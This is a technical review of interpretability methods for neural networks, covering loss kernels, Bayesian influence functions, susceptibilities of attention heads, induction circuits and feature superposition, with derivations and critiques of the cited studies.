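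In the third row, each loss depends on only one of $a+b$ and $a-b$, and these vary independently only if $a$ and $b$ have equal variances. If the variance of $a$ is 4 and that of $b$ is 1, the correlation between the two losses is 0.36. When the variances are equal, one could argue that the mechanisms are separate. Adam and colleagues similarly say that mechanisms in a real network may separate only after a change of coordinates.

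Two losses that depend on the same single weight can also have zero covariance, and no change of coordinates explains this zero. Suppose the loss is $(a-1)^2$ on one input and $(a+1)^2$ on another, so the two losses are lowest at opposite values of the weight $a$. If $a$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of $s$, the covariance is $2s^2 - 4s$, which is zero when $s = 2$. When $s$ is below 2, the covariance is negative because small movements of $a$ away from 0 lower one loss and raise the other. When $s$ is above 2, it is positive because large movements in either direction raise both losses.

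The opposite error is also possible, because two losses can be correlated without depending on any of the same weights. In the earlier example with losses $a^2$ and $b^2$, there might be a third training input whose loss is low only when $a+b$ is near zero. If the distribution of the weights is then proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12[a^2+b^2+(a+b)^2])$, the correlation between $a$ and $b$ is −0.5, and the correlation between $a^2$ and $b^2$ is 0.25. These two losses vary together because the third input links the two weights.

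### A network that learned two kinds of arithmetic

Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer that they had trained on addition and division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. They gave each task its own tokens to encourage the network to develop separate mechanisms. The network learned both tasks perfectly on its training data.

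They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between an addition and a division were close to zero, while those between two inputs from the same task were much larger. To display this structure, they converted each correlation into a distance, $1 - R$, and used UMAP, which maps the inputs so that near neighbours stay close. Addition and division formed separate clusters. A small third cluster contained the divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero.

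This agrees with the prediction but does not confirm that the two tasks use separate weights, because nobody knows how this network performs them. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether its mechanisms meet the conditions of their proof. Some of the separation also comes from the tasks' separate tokens. Each token has its own input and output weights, so some weights that matter for addition could not affect division, whatever the network learned. Sharing number tokens between the tasks would make the test harder. A more direct test would be to remove the weights that matter most for addition and measure accuracy on division.

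### A map of ImageNet

The larger experiment used Inception-v1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Adam and colleagues ran 15 chains, kept 500 sets of weights from each, and calculated the correlations between the losses on 10,000 photographs that the network had not trained on. Photographs with highly correlated losses often shared a colour, texture, shape or subject.

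The researchers compared the kernel with WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes. The map had one large region for animals and another for objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Within the animal region, dogs, primates, birds and insects each had their own area.

The losses on two photographs of the same class can vary together even if the network has learned nothing about them. Each class has weights in the final layer that affect its score, so noise in these weights raises or lowers the losses on all photographs of that class together. After only ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network, the photographs' labels could be recovered perfectly from the correlations. Links between photographs with the same label were therefore removed before the map was drawn.

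This makes it harder to attribute the map to labels alone, but some of the effect may remain. In a trained network, photographs of two similar dog breeds tend to produce similar activations just before the final layer. Noise in the final layer would then affect their losses in related ways, even though their labels differ. Keeping the final layer fixed during sampling would remove this effect.

In the appendices, the researchers measured the match with WordNet by a ratio called lift. For each photograph, they took the 30 others most correlated with it, excluding those with the same label. They divided the share of these neighbours that belonged to the same wider category by the share expected by chance. For example, if 40% of a mammal photograph's neighbours were also mammals and chance would give 10%, the lift would be 4. The lift was above 1 and was higher for more specific classes, but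 it peaked at intermediate levels of the hierarchy, since almost any two photographs share a very broad category and few share a very narrow one.

The untrained network provided a second baseline. With same-label links removed, its map had almost no structure apart from a few outliers. Animals began to separate from objects by training step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and the map was complete by step 5,298. The structure therefore came from training, not from the architecture or the photographs alone.

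Neither baseline shows that the loss kernel reveals more than simpler measures of similarity. Photographs of dogs look alike and produce similar activations, so a map based on activations might match WordNet just as well. Adam and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they describe how the loss kernel relates to similarity between activations as an open question.

In another test, they gave 1,000 training photographs wrong labels and trained the network until it had memorised them. The average variance of the loss was 2.138 on these photographs and 1.112 on the others. A mislabelled photograph had a higher variance than a correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. This makes sense if memorising an exception requires precise weights, which small changes easily disrupt. The mislabelled photographs also formed a cluster on the map. The network may use some of the same weights to memorise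 them, or their losses may all rise whenever a change to the weights harms the network.

### What covariance predicts about the training data

The same covariance also answers a question about training. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*),$$

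where $\phi$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test input, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a singular model the loss is flat in some directions, so $H$ has no inverse. Exact duplicates cause the same failure when researchers calculate partial correlations.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by replacing the single set of trained weights with a distribution. If they multiply the loss on example $i$ by a factor $\beta_i$ and set the overall $\beta$ to 1, then

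$$\frac{\partial\,E[\phi(w)]}{\partial \beta_i}\bigg|_{\beta_i=1} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\phi(w)\big).$$

This is the Bayesian influence function. Raising $\beta_i$ makes weights with a high loss on example $i$ less probable. If those weights also tend to give a high loss on the test input, the average test loss falls. For instance, if the covariance is 0.2, making the example count 1% more lowers the average test loss by about 0.002. If $\phi$ is instead measured on a component of the network, the same reasoning leads to susceptibilities.

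When both of its inputs are losses, the Bayesian influence function is the negative of the loss kernel. Adam and colleagues treat training and test examples alike and use the covariances to map relations among all examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same covariance to detect anomalies.

The link means that, for networks drawn from the local Gibbs distribution, the kernel gives the exact rate at which the average loss on one input changes with the importance of another. Ordinary training does not draw networks from this distribution, so experiments are needed to test whether the prediction holds for retrained networks.

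Kreer and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with about 2 million weights. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the losses with the predictions. Their method predicted these losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula, and better than two simpler methods. But the scores varied considerably when they repeated the experiment with different random seeds. They conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

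The results were worse for a small language model, Pythia-14M, which Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned on random subsets of Wikipedia articles. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.110 for their method, 0.221 for EK-FAC, and 0.198 for a method that multiplies the two gradients together. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, though 0.110 was the best score from a wide search over the sampler's settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to improve it. They may be right, but so far the evidence that these covariances predict the results of retraining comes from experiments on images.

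The correlations in a larger language model, Pythia-2.8B, are easier to interpret. The losses on "She" and its French equivalent "elle" varied together, as did those on "3" and "three", and on "objectives" and "goals". The researchers changed only the attention layers' weights in these tests, so noise in the output weights could not have produced these correlations.

### How the result depends on the sampler

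How far the weights move affects which inputs look related. When Adam and colleagues used a low $\gamma$, which lets the weights move further, photographs of similar colour tended to be neighbours. As they raised $\gamma$, colour had less influence and the match with WordNet improved. The kernel changed little once $\gamma$ reached about 900 to 1,500, and the main experiment used 4,000.

The match with WordNet therefore depends partly on the chosen value of $\gamma$. The match may still be real, since the network may use colour and category at different scales. But a researcher who does not already know the right hierarchy has nothing to check that choice against. Reporting the kernel at several values of $\gamma$ would show which relations are stable.

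At high $\gamma$, the loss kernel may also have more in common with a simpler method than its definition suggests. If the losses are roughly linear near $w^*$, the covariance is approximately

$$K(z,z') \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\big(n\beta\,\bar H + \gamma I\big)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z'),$$

where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. The ImageNet experiment used $n\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 4{,}000$. The $\gamma$ term is therefore larger in every direction in which the average loss has a curvature below 200. Much of a singular model's loss landscape is flat, so this probably includes most directions. The approximation then reduces to the dot product of the two gradients divided by $\gamma$, which needs no sampling. The losses also have curved parts, which the sampled kernel includes and this dot product omits. Comparing the two on the same photographs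 would show how much the sampling adds.

Changing the scale can reverse the sign of a relation. For a photograph of a lemon, Kreer and colleagues found that photographs of oranges had a helpful influence according to their method and a harmful one according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both results may be correct. At a coarse scale, learning about oranges helps a network recognise fruit, while at a fine scale the network has to tell oranges from lemons. The covariance of the losses $(a-1)^2$ and $(a+1)^2$ also changes sign with scale, since it is negative when the weight $a$ moves a little and positive when it moves a lot.

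SGLD also may not sample the intended distribution. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that existing proofs of its accuracy assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. Even deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions, exceed this limit, because the loss of a network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$ and its gradient grows too fast when $N > 1$.

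Since theory offers no guarantee, they tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the local learning coefficient can be calculated exactly. Plain SGLD gave accurate averages only at step sizes where many of its runs also broke down. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning, whereas the preconditioned version failed obviously when the step size was too large. These tests cover only the local learning coefficient, a single number that summarises the whole region, so a sampler could estimate it correctly and still be wrong about the covariance between two particular inputs.

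Too few samples create false correlations as well. With 100 independent sets of weights, unrelated losses typically show a correlation of around 0.1, positive or negative. With 7,500, as in the ImageNet experiment, this falls to about 0.01. But successive steps of a chain resemble each other, so the effective number of samples is smaller. Chance also matters more when a researcher picks the highest correlations from about 50 million pairs of photographs.

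Each sample requires running the network on every input. The ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs, though researchers need to compute it only once for each network and setting. Kreer and colleagues found their covariance method about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a few short texts and the largest Pythia models in their comparison, but about five times slower on the small image classifier.

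The kernel also describes only networks whose weights are close to those of one trained network. Another training run might reach the same accuracy with different weights and couple different pairs of inputs.

### Correlation and causation in the loss kernel

Adam and colleagues state that the kernel shows functional correlation, not causation, and they recommend it for finding hypotheses to test. It is still closer to an experiment than a correlation between activations is, because the researcher adds random noise to the weights and observes what changes. The kernel does not show which weights matter, because it combines the effects of all of them in one number and because the training loss can make separate weights vary together, as in the example with the third input.

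A researcher could follow up a high correlation between the losses on two photographs by repeating the sampling while allowing only one layer to vary at a time. If the correlation persisted for only one layer, the researcher could look for shared weights there by ablating parts of the layer and checking whether the network fails on both photographs while still recognising unrelated ones.

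## Can components be grouped by how they respond to changes in the data?

The loss kernel does not show which parts of a network matter for a given input. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured each component separately. They calculated how an attention head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of data, such as computer code, and looked for heads with similar responses. In a small language model, this separated the heads of a known circuit from the others. The method changes the weights of only one head at a time, so heads that respond alike need not depend on each other.

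### The response as a covariance

Let $q$ be the training distribution, $q'$ the distribution of computer code, and $h$ the share of code that a researcher mixes in:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'.$$

The average loss on the mixture is $L_h(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w)$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on code minus the loss on the training data.

Baker and colleagues sample weights from the local Gibbs distribution. Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights. When the data come from the mixture, its average is

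$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{N(h)}{Z(h)} = \frac{\int \phi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_h(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta L_h(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw},$$

where $\pi(w)$ is the factor that keeps the weights close to their trained values. Differentiating the exponential with respect to $h$ multiplies it by $-n\beta\,\Delta L(w)$. At $h = 0$ this gives

$$\frac{N'}{Z} = -n\beta\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle, \qquad \frac{Z'}{Z} = -n\beta\,\langle\Delta L\rangle.$$

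By the quotient rule, the derivative of the average is

$$\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = \frac{N'}{Z} - \frac{N}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z'}{Z} = -n\beta\,\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big).$$

The bracket is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$. Baker and colleagues divide by $n\beta$ and call the result the susceptibility:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

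All the averages on the right use the original data, so researchers can estimate the response to many shifts from the same sampled weights, without training on any of the mixtures.

To connect the response to one component $C$, Baker and colleagues split the weights into those inside the component and the rest, $u$. They then choose

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big].$$

The delta function holds every weight outside the component at its trained value, which leaves only the rise in the overall loss when this component's weights move. The average rise is proportional to an estimate of the component's local learning coefficient, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that coefficient changes as the data shift.

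The shift can be as small as a single token $y$ in a single context $x$, and $\Delta L$ is then the loss on that token minus the average loss. Averaging these per-token susceptibilities over a dataset should give the response to the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues estimated both and found a correlation of 0.958 between them. The slope was 9.79, and its theoretical value is 10 because they had mixed in only 10% of each dataset.

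### Expression and suppression

Suppose that sampling moves a head's weights between two settings, each equally often. The overall loss is 0.1 above its trained value in one setting and 0.3 above it in the other, so its variance is 0.01. Four tokens might have these losses:

| Token's loss when the overall rise is 0.1 | Token's loss when it is 0.3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.02 |
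| 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.005 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.01 |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | +0.02 |

Baker and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$. At that value, if the token in the top row made up 1% of the data, the average rise would change by about 30 × (−0.02) × 0.01 = −0.006, from 0.200 to 0.194.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as expression, where the head helps to predict the token. In that case, weight changes that make the token less likely also tend to make the model worse overall. They interpret a positive susceptibility as suppression, where the head makes the token less likely, for instance by making a different continuation more likely.

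A positive value is weaker evidence than this reading suggests. In the table, the second and third rows both have positive values, although the head slightly helps to predict the second token and the loss on the third does not depend on the head. A token has zero susceptibility when its loss varies with the head as much as the average loss does. Baker and colleagues also subtract each head's mean before analysing the values, which makes the values relative to a typical token. "Suppression" may therefore only mean that the head helps to predict this token less than most others. Checking the sign of the covariance with the token's own loss would distinguish this from actual suppression.

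### From responses to groups

The response matrix has one row for each token (or dataset) and one column for each head. Two heads respond alike if their columns rise and fall together. Baker and colleagues look for such groups with principal component analysis, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Each pattern, or principal component, has a value for every token and a loading for every head. The loadings suggest which heads belong together, and the tokens with the most extreme values suggest what the group responds to.

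The justification is that the responses may come from a limited number of regularities in language. If so, the response matrix is a product,

$$X = CP,$$

where $C$ describes how strongly each data shift contains each regularity, and $P$ how strongly each head responds to it. Baker and colleagues derive this for shifts that change which token follows a context but leave the contexts alone. They cannot observe $C$ or $P$ directly, and $X$ does not determine them, because $(CA)(A^{-1}P)$ gives the same matrix for any invertible $A$. Principal component analysis picks one solution by requiring the patterns to be perpendicular. Real regularities need not be, so one principal component may mix several of them.

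Biologists group genes in much the same way. They expose cells to drugs or other conditions, measure the activity of thousands of genes, and put genes whose activity varies together in the same module. A gene of unknown function presumably shares the function of the other genes in its module. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, call this reasoning "guilt-by-association" and consider their own method almost identical, with heads in place of genes and tokens in place of cells. The analogy extends to a weakness in this reasoning, since one signal can switch on two genes whose products do unrelated jobs.

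### A known circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Earlier studies had identified its induction circuit, which predicts repeated sequences such as "the cat … the cat", so the researchers could compare their results with a known answer. The circuit consists of two previous-token heads and a current-token head in the first layer, and two induction heads in the second.

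They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, legal opinions, patents, emails and mathematics problems, and analysed the two layers separately. The first three principal components explained these shares of the variance:

| Principal component | First layer | Second layer | Tokens at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, against word starts and spaces |
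| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings, against induction patterns |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, among others |

The first principal component had nearly the same loading on every head, so it does not divide the heads into groups. Baker and colleagues interpret this component as the model's ability to split text into words.

The second had positive loadings on exactly the five heads of the induction circuit and negative loadings on the other eleven. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 127 ways to divide each layer's eight heads into two groups, so if every division were equally likely, the probability of matching both layers by chance would be 1 in 16,129. The result also held in all four models trained from different random starting weights.

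The third was less clear. Five heads had positive loadings, and earlier ablations had linked three of these to closing brackets. One of the other two seems to specialise in verb phrases and similar patterns.

Separate analyses of the two layers cannot by themselves show that heads in different layers belong to one circuit. The analyses are linked through the data, because induction patterns are prominent in the second principal component of both. When Wang and colleagues later combined the layers in one matrix, the loadings on the second principal component were broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. The circuit's heads stood out only relative to the other heads in their own layer, so a researcher who did not know the circuit might have concluded that the main division was between the layers. The combined matrix also does not show that the induction heads use the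 previous-token heads' output.

### Why the informative patterns explain so little

The 0.39% share is small mostly because the uniform response is so large. Excluding the first principal component, the second component explains 39% of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45% in the second layer.

The heads' uniform response limits what simple correlations between them can reveal. With eight standardised columns, a first principal component that explains 95.34% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.95 between heads, and 99.14% implies about 0.99. A graph with an edge for every correlation above 0.9 would therefore connect most of the heads in each layer. Only small departures from the common response distinguish the heads, much as some low-variance directions helped Cocco and colleagues predict protein contacts.

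Some of the uniformity may come from the way the susceptibility is defined. The delta function applies only to averages that include $\phi_C$. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate $\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle$ and $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ by moving one head's weights, but $\langle\Delta L\rangle$ by moving all the weights in the network. Their estimate is equivalent to

$$\hat\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_C(\phi_C, \Delta L) + \langle\phi_C\rangle_C\,\big(\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle\Delta L\rangle_C\big),$$

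where the subscripts show which weights move. If moving one head changes most losses only slightly, the last bracket is almost the same for every head. It describes how much more a token's loss rises than the average loss when the whole network changes. Standardising the columns removes the factor in front of the bracket, so this term alone would give all the heads nearly identical columns.

The tokens with high values would probably be those that the trained model predicts confidently, such as word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, because their losses can rise the most. Calculating all the averages while varying only one head's weights would show how much of the first principal component remains.

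The uniform response may also explain why susceptibilities did not match the effects of ablation in one comparison. For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues found negligible correlations between each token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after they set the head to zero. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. But if a negative susceptibility meant that the head helps to predict a token, removing the head should raise the loss more for tokens with negative values. A pattern common to all the heads cannot track what is specific to one, so repeating the comparison without the first principal component would be a fairer test.

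*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) provides better evidence that the second principal component matters. Wang and Murfet retrained the small transformer after changing the weight of the tokens with large negative values on that component, which are mostly induction patterns. When they gave these tokens a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made the heads form earlier. Models trained with the quadrupled weight often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two in models trained on the original data. They trained four models in each condition.

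This confirms that the principal component identifies data that the circuit depends on. The susceptibilities may not have been necessary, however, because a model that gets little reward for copying repeated sequences probably will not learn to copy them, regardless of how a researcher selects the examples. Removing repeated pairs of tokens with a simple rule would be a useful comparison.

### How the groups develop during training

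Wang and colleagues followed the same small transformer through training. They gave each token a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, and used UMAP to map the tokens at four points between step 900 and step 49,900.

At step 900, the first principal component explained 98.81% of the variance, and the map was long and thin, with different kinds of tokens mixed together. By the end, the component explained 95.19%, and word starts, word endings, numbers and induction patterns occupied different regions. The map thickened noticeably between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as induction patterns moved to one side. Over the same period, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Independent measurements of the induction heads also change most during this period, which supports the interpretation.

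The map also contained an unexpected group, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". It consisted of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, and it was separate from the main body. Tokens farther out along the fin generally had more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. They suggest that the model learned to count spaces, possibly using many heads together, though they cannot fully explain how.

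The gradient along the fin could arise without the model counting spaces. A long run of spaces makes another space easier to predict, and the heads' responses could change gradually with the model's confidence. Researchers could test this by comparing runs of different lengths in which the next space is equally predictable. The result may also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the one used here often treats spaces as separate tokens.

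Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for models trained from four random starting points. The maps looked very similar, although the heads that performed tasks such as induction differed between models. They conclude that the overall organisation may follow from the architecture and the data, while the role of each head is partly accidental. That is plausible, but it also means that the maps match in how they group tokens, not in how they group heads. The four models learned from the same kind of text, so similar maps of that text do not show that the models use similar mechanisms.

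UMAP can distort distances, and its maps can look more evenly filled than the original data, so Wang and colleagues draw conclusions only from large features of the maps. They checked that the spacing tokens stayed separate when they nearly tripled the number of neighbours that UMAP considers.

### Larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 780,000 tokens in context using Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. They subtracted each token's average response across heads to remove the pattern that is uniform across heads. They then connected each token to those with the most similar responses and searched this graph for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's connections that lead out of it.

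The researchers found 510 groups. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk used for multiplication and one that marks italics. Others combine different tokens with the same role, such as the letters "h", "u" and "y" when each is a variable after a multiplication sign. A language model labeled the groups, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of 30 randomly sampled groups, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

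These groups contain tokens, not components, so they suggest which inputs the network handles similarly. Identifying the components responsible would require going back to the individual heads' responses. Gordon and colleagues argue that two uses of an opening bracket involve different mechanisms because they fall in different groups, but a single mechanism that responds more strongly in one context could also separate them.

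To check the groups, Gordon and colleagues compared them with SAE features from a larger model, Pythia-70M. A group matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on the group's tokens but not on those of other groups. Of the 510 groups, 259 had a match. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this figure, because several SAE features can fire on one token while their method puts each token in at most one group. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the match rate for a simpler grouping, such as one based on each token and the token before it.

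The same groups stayed clustered when the researchers recalculated the responses in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their conductance was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because a set containing only exponents in mathematics problems might cluster in any model that had learned basic notation. Searching for new groups in the larger models produced only 241 to 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling becomes harder, distances become noisier, and larger models respond to more patterns, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

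Baker and colleagues spent about \$2,000 to measure all 384 heads of Pythia-410M at one point in training, and about \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, so cost is not the main obstacle at this scale. They do not expect principal component analysis alone to find interesting structure in larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences.

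Sampling may be a more serious problem. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that the standard sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they held the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull towards those values and contained no information about the loss. They were estimating local learning coefficients, but susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling, so susceptibility estimates for models of this size may describe networks that no longer behave like the original.

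Ji and colleagues instead restricted their samples to weights that preserve the predictions. They also measured how sharply the predictions change when each component's weights move, and compared this with the effect of removing the component. Between adjacent training checkpoints, changes in the two measures had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation was a trend across the whole model, similar to the uniform response in the 3-million-parameter transformer.

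### The limits of a first-order response

The susceptibility is a derivative, so it predicts the effect of a very small shift in the data. A second experiment by Wang and Murfet shows how the prediction can fail for a larger shift. They used small transformers trained to tell whether brackets are correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket.

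The researchers used susceptibilities to design two sets of extra strings, one meant to raise the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution and the other to raise that of the counting solution. In theory, raising a solution's coefficient makes training less likely to produce it. With the first set, all 100 retrained models learned to count, as predicted, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

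The other set lowered the coefficients of both solutions, but lowered the nesting solution's more. This still favoured nesting, and average accuracy rose to 0.497. The prediction would therefore look successful from accuracy alone, although the reason for it was wrong. Wang and Murfet suggest that the shift was too large for the linear approximation. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) partly addresses this by also estimating responses at data mixtures away from the training distribution.

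The calculated response also differs from what happens when a network continues to train. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the framework does not test whether the response is reproducible, because there are no repeated training runs to compare.

### The choice of probes and components

Two heads can respond alike on one collection of data and differently on another. If one head handles closing brackets and another handles closing quotation marks, a collection of mathematics problems might not distinguish them, but adding novels could. Baker and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of responses across datasets, because a dataset that differs more from the training data will generally produce larger responses.

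Researchers also choose the components in advance. If one head performs two functions, its column combines the responses of both, and the head may resemble neither of the groups it belongs to. Baker and colleagues analysed only attention heads, in a model with no MLP layers. In most language models, analysing only attention heads would leave out a large share of the weights.

### A shared response and a shared mechanism

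The best evidence that susceptibilities reflect a system's internal workings comes from programs that are fully understood. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) studied 38,019 simple automata in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*. Each automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between five internal states, and accepts or rejects the string. All of them gave the right answers on a fixed set of test strings, but in different ways. Some used separate intermediate states for accepted and rejected strings.

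Snikkers and colleagues prove that this separation limits the rank of two blocks of the response matrix. One block contains the responses of the accepting side's components to rejected strings, and the other contains those of the rejecting side's components to accepted strings. Each block has a rank of at most 2, so all its rows are combinations of the same two patterns. In their numerical tests, the low ranks occurred only in automata with separate paths. The responses therefore depend on how an automaton reaches its answer as well as on the answer. The result does not establish that any two components with similar responses work together.

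Sampling one head at a time may not reveal how two heads depend on each other. Let $a$ be a weight in one head and $b$ a weight in another, both with a trained value of 0. Suppose the loss is $a^2 + b^2$ in one network and $(a+b)^2$ in a second. When only $a$ moves, the loss is $a^2$ in both networks, and when only $b$ moves, it is $b^2$ in both, so sampling one head at a time gives the same result for both networks. But a change in $b$ can cancel the effect of a change in $a$ only in the second network.

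Moving both heads together reveals the difference. As in the formula for epistasis, Ji and colleagues take the rise in loss after a joint change and subtract the rises after the two separate changes. For the first network this gives 0, and for the second

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab.$$

Ji and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B, the interaction between two components' weights tracks the interaction between their ablations. The model has 144 attention heads and MLP layers in total, or 10,296 pairs. Researchers could use similar susceptibilities to help decide which pairs to measure first, although this method would miss coupled pairs that respond to different data.

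## Do correlations in the training data become couplings in the model?

Susceptibilities describe how a trained network would respond to slightly different data, but data also shapes the network during training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that structure in the training data determines the structure inside a model, which in turn determines how the model behaves on new inputs.

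We can't reliably infer that a model has coupled two features because they usually occur together in the training data, or that they occurred together in the data because they have similar directions inside the model. Both inferences are sometimes correct, but whether a correlation becomes a coupling also depends on the model's capacity, how strongly training penalises large weights, and what the task requires.

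### Superposition and interference

A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. It can do this through superposition, giving the features overlapping directions from which the network can still recover each feature approximately. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how correlations between features affect this arrangement.

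They used autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The same weights do both jobs. Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in a space of $m$ dimensions, and the network rebuilds the feature's value $f_i$ as

$$\hat f_i = \sigma\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $b_i$ is a bias and $\sigma$ is either a rectifier or, in a linear autoencoder, nothing at all. The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is the interference, which is whatever the other active features add or subtract. Couplings are easy to read in such a network, because feature $j$ can affect the reconstruction of feature $i$ only if $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$ is not zero.

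In the usual account, interference is noise that the network has to remove. Suppose two features share one dimension, with weights of 1 and −1. When only the first is active, the outputs before the rectifier are 1 and −1, and the rectifier turns the −1 into the correct value of 0. When both are active, they cancel and the network loses both. This arrangement suits features that rarely occur together.

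Features that always occur together can also share a dimension by pointing in the same direction. If both have a weight of $1/\sqrt2$, each reconstruction gets 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The squared weights sum to 1 here and to 2 in the opposed pair, so weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the shared direction. But if one feature occurs alone, the network reconstructs both at 0.5.

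The same reasoning works for many features. If their values, measured from their means, vary in at most $m$ independent directions, the best linear autoencoder rebuilds them perfectly, and the interference on feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j = (1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,f_i.$$

The other features provide exactly what is missing from the feature's own signal. The squared weights then sum to $m$, whereas they would sum to roughly the number of features if the network represented each one at full strength and filtered out the interference.

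### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 12 on/off features, one for each month of the year. For each sample, they picked a point in the year and switched on each month with a probability that falls with its distance from that point. With their listed settings, two neighbouring months are both on in about a quarter of the samples, and two opposite months, such as January and July, are both on in about one in 200.

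They then trained autoencoders with a rectifier and different numbers of dimensions on these data:

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the 12 features | Neighbouring months | Opposite months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Circle | Help to rebuild each other | Suppress each other |
| 6 to 10 | Opposed pairs | Perpendicular, if the pairs are exact | Suppress each other |
| 12 | A separate direction for each | No effect | No effect |

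When the months are arranged in a circle, most of a month's reconstruction comes from other months. In a linear autoencoder with two dimensions, a month contributes to the reconstruction of another $k$ steps away with weight $\tfrac16\cos(30^\circ k)$. January's reconstruction therefore has a weight of 0.17 from January itself, 0.14 each from December and February, and −0.17 from July. With six dimensions, each of six opposed pairs can have its own axis, and the autoencoder with a rectifier uses that solution instead.

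The correlation between January and February is the same in every row of the table, but the two months are strongly coupled in the first row and independent in the last. In the middle row, the remaining couplings are between months that almost never occur together. Someone who knew only the correlations could not have predicted which network they had.

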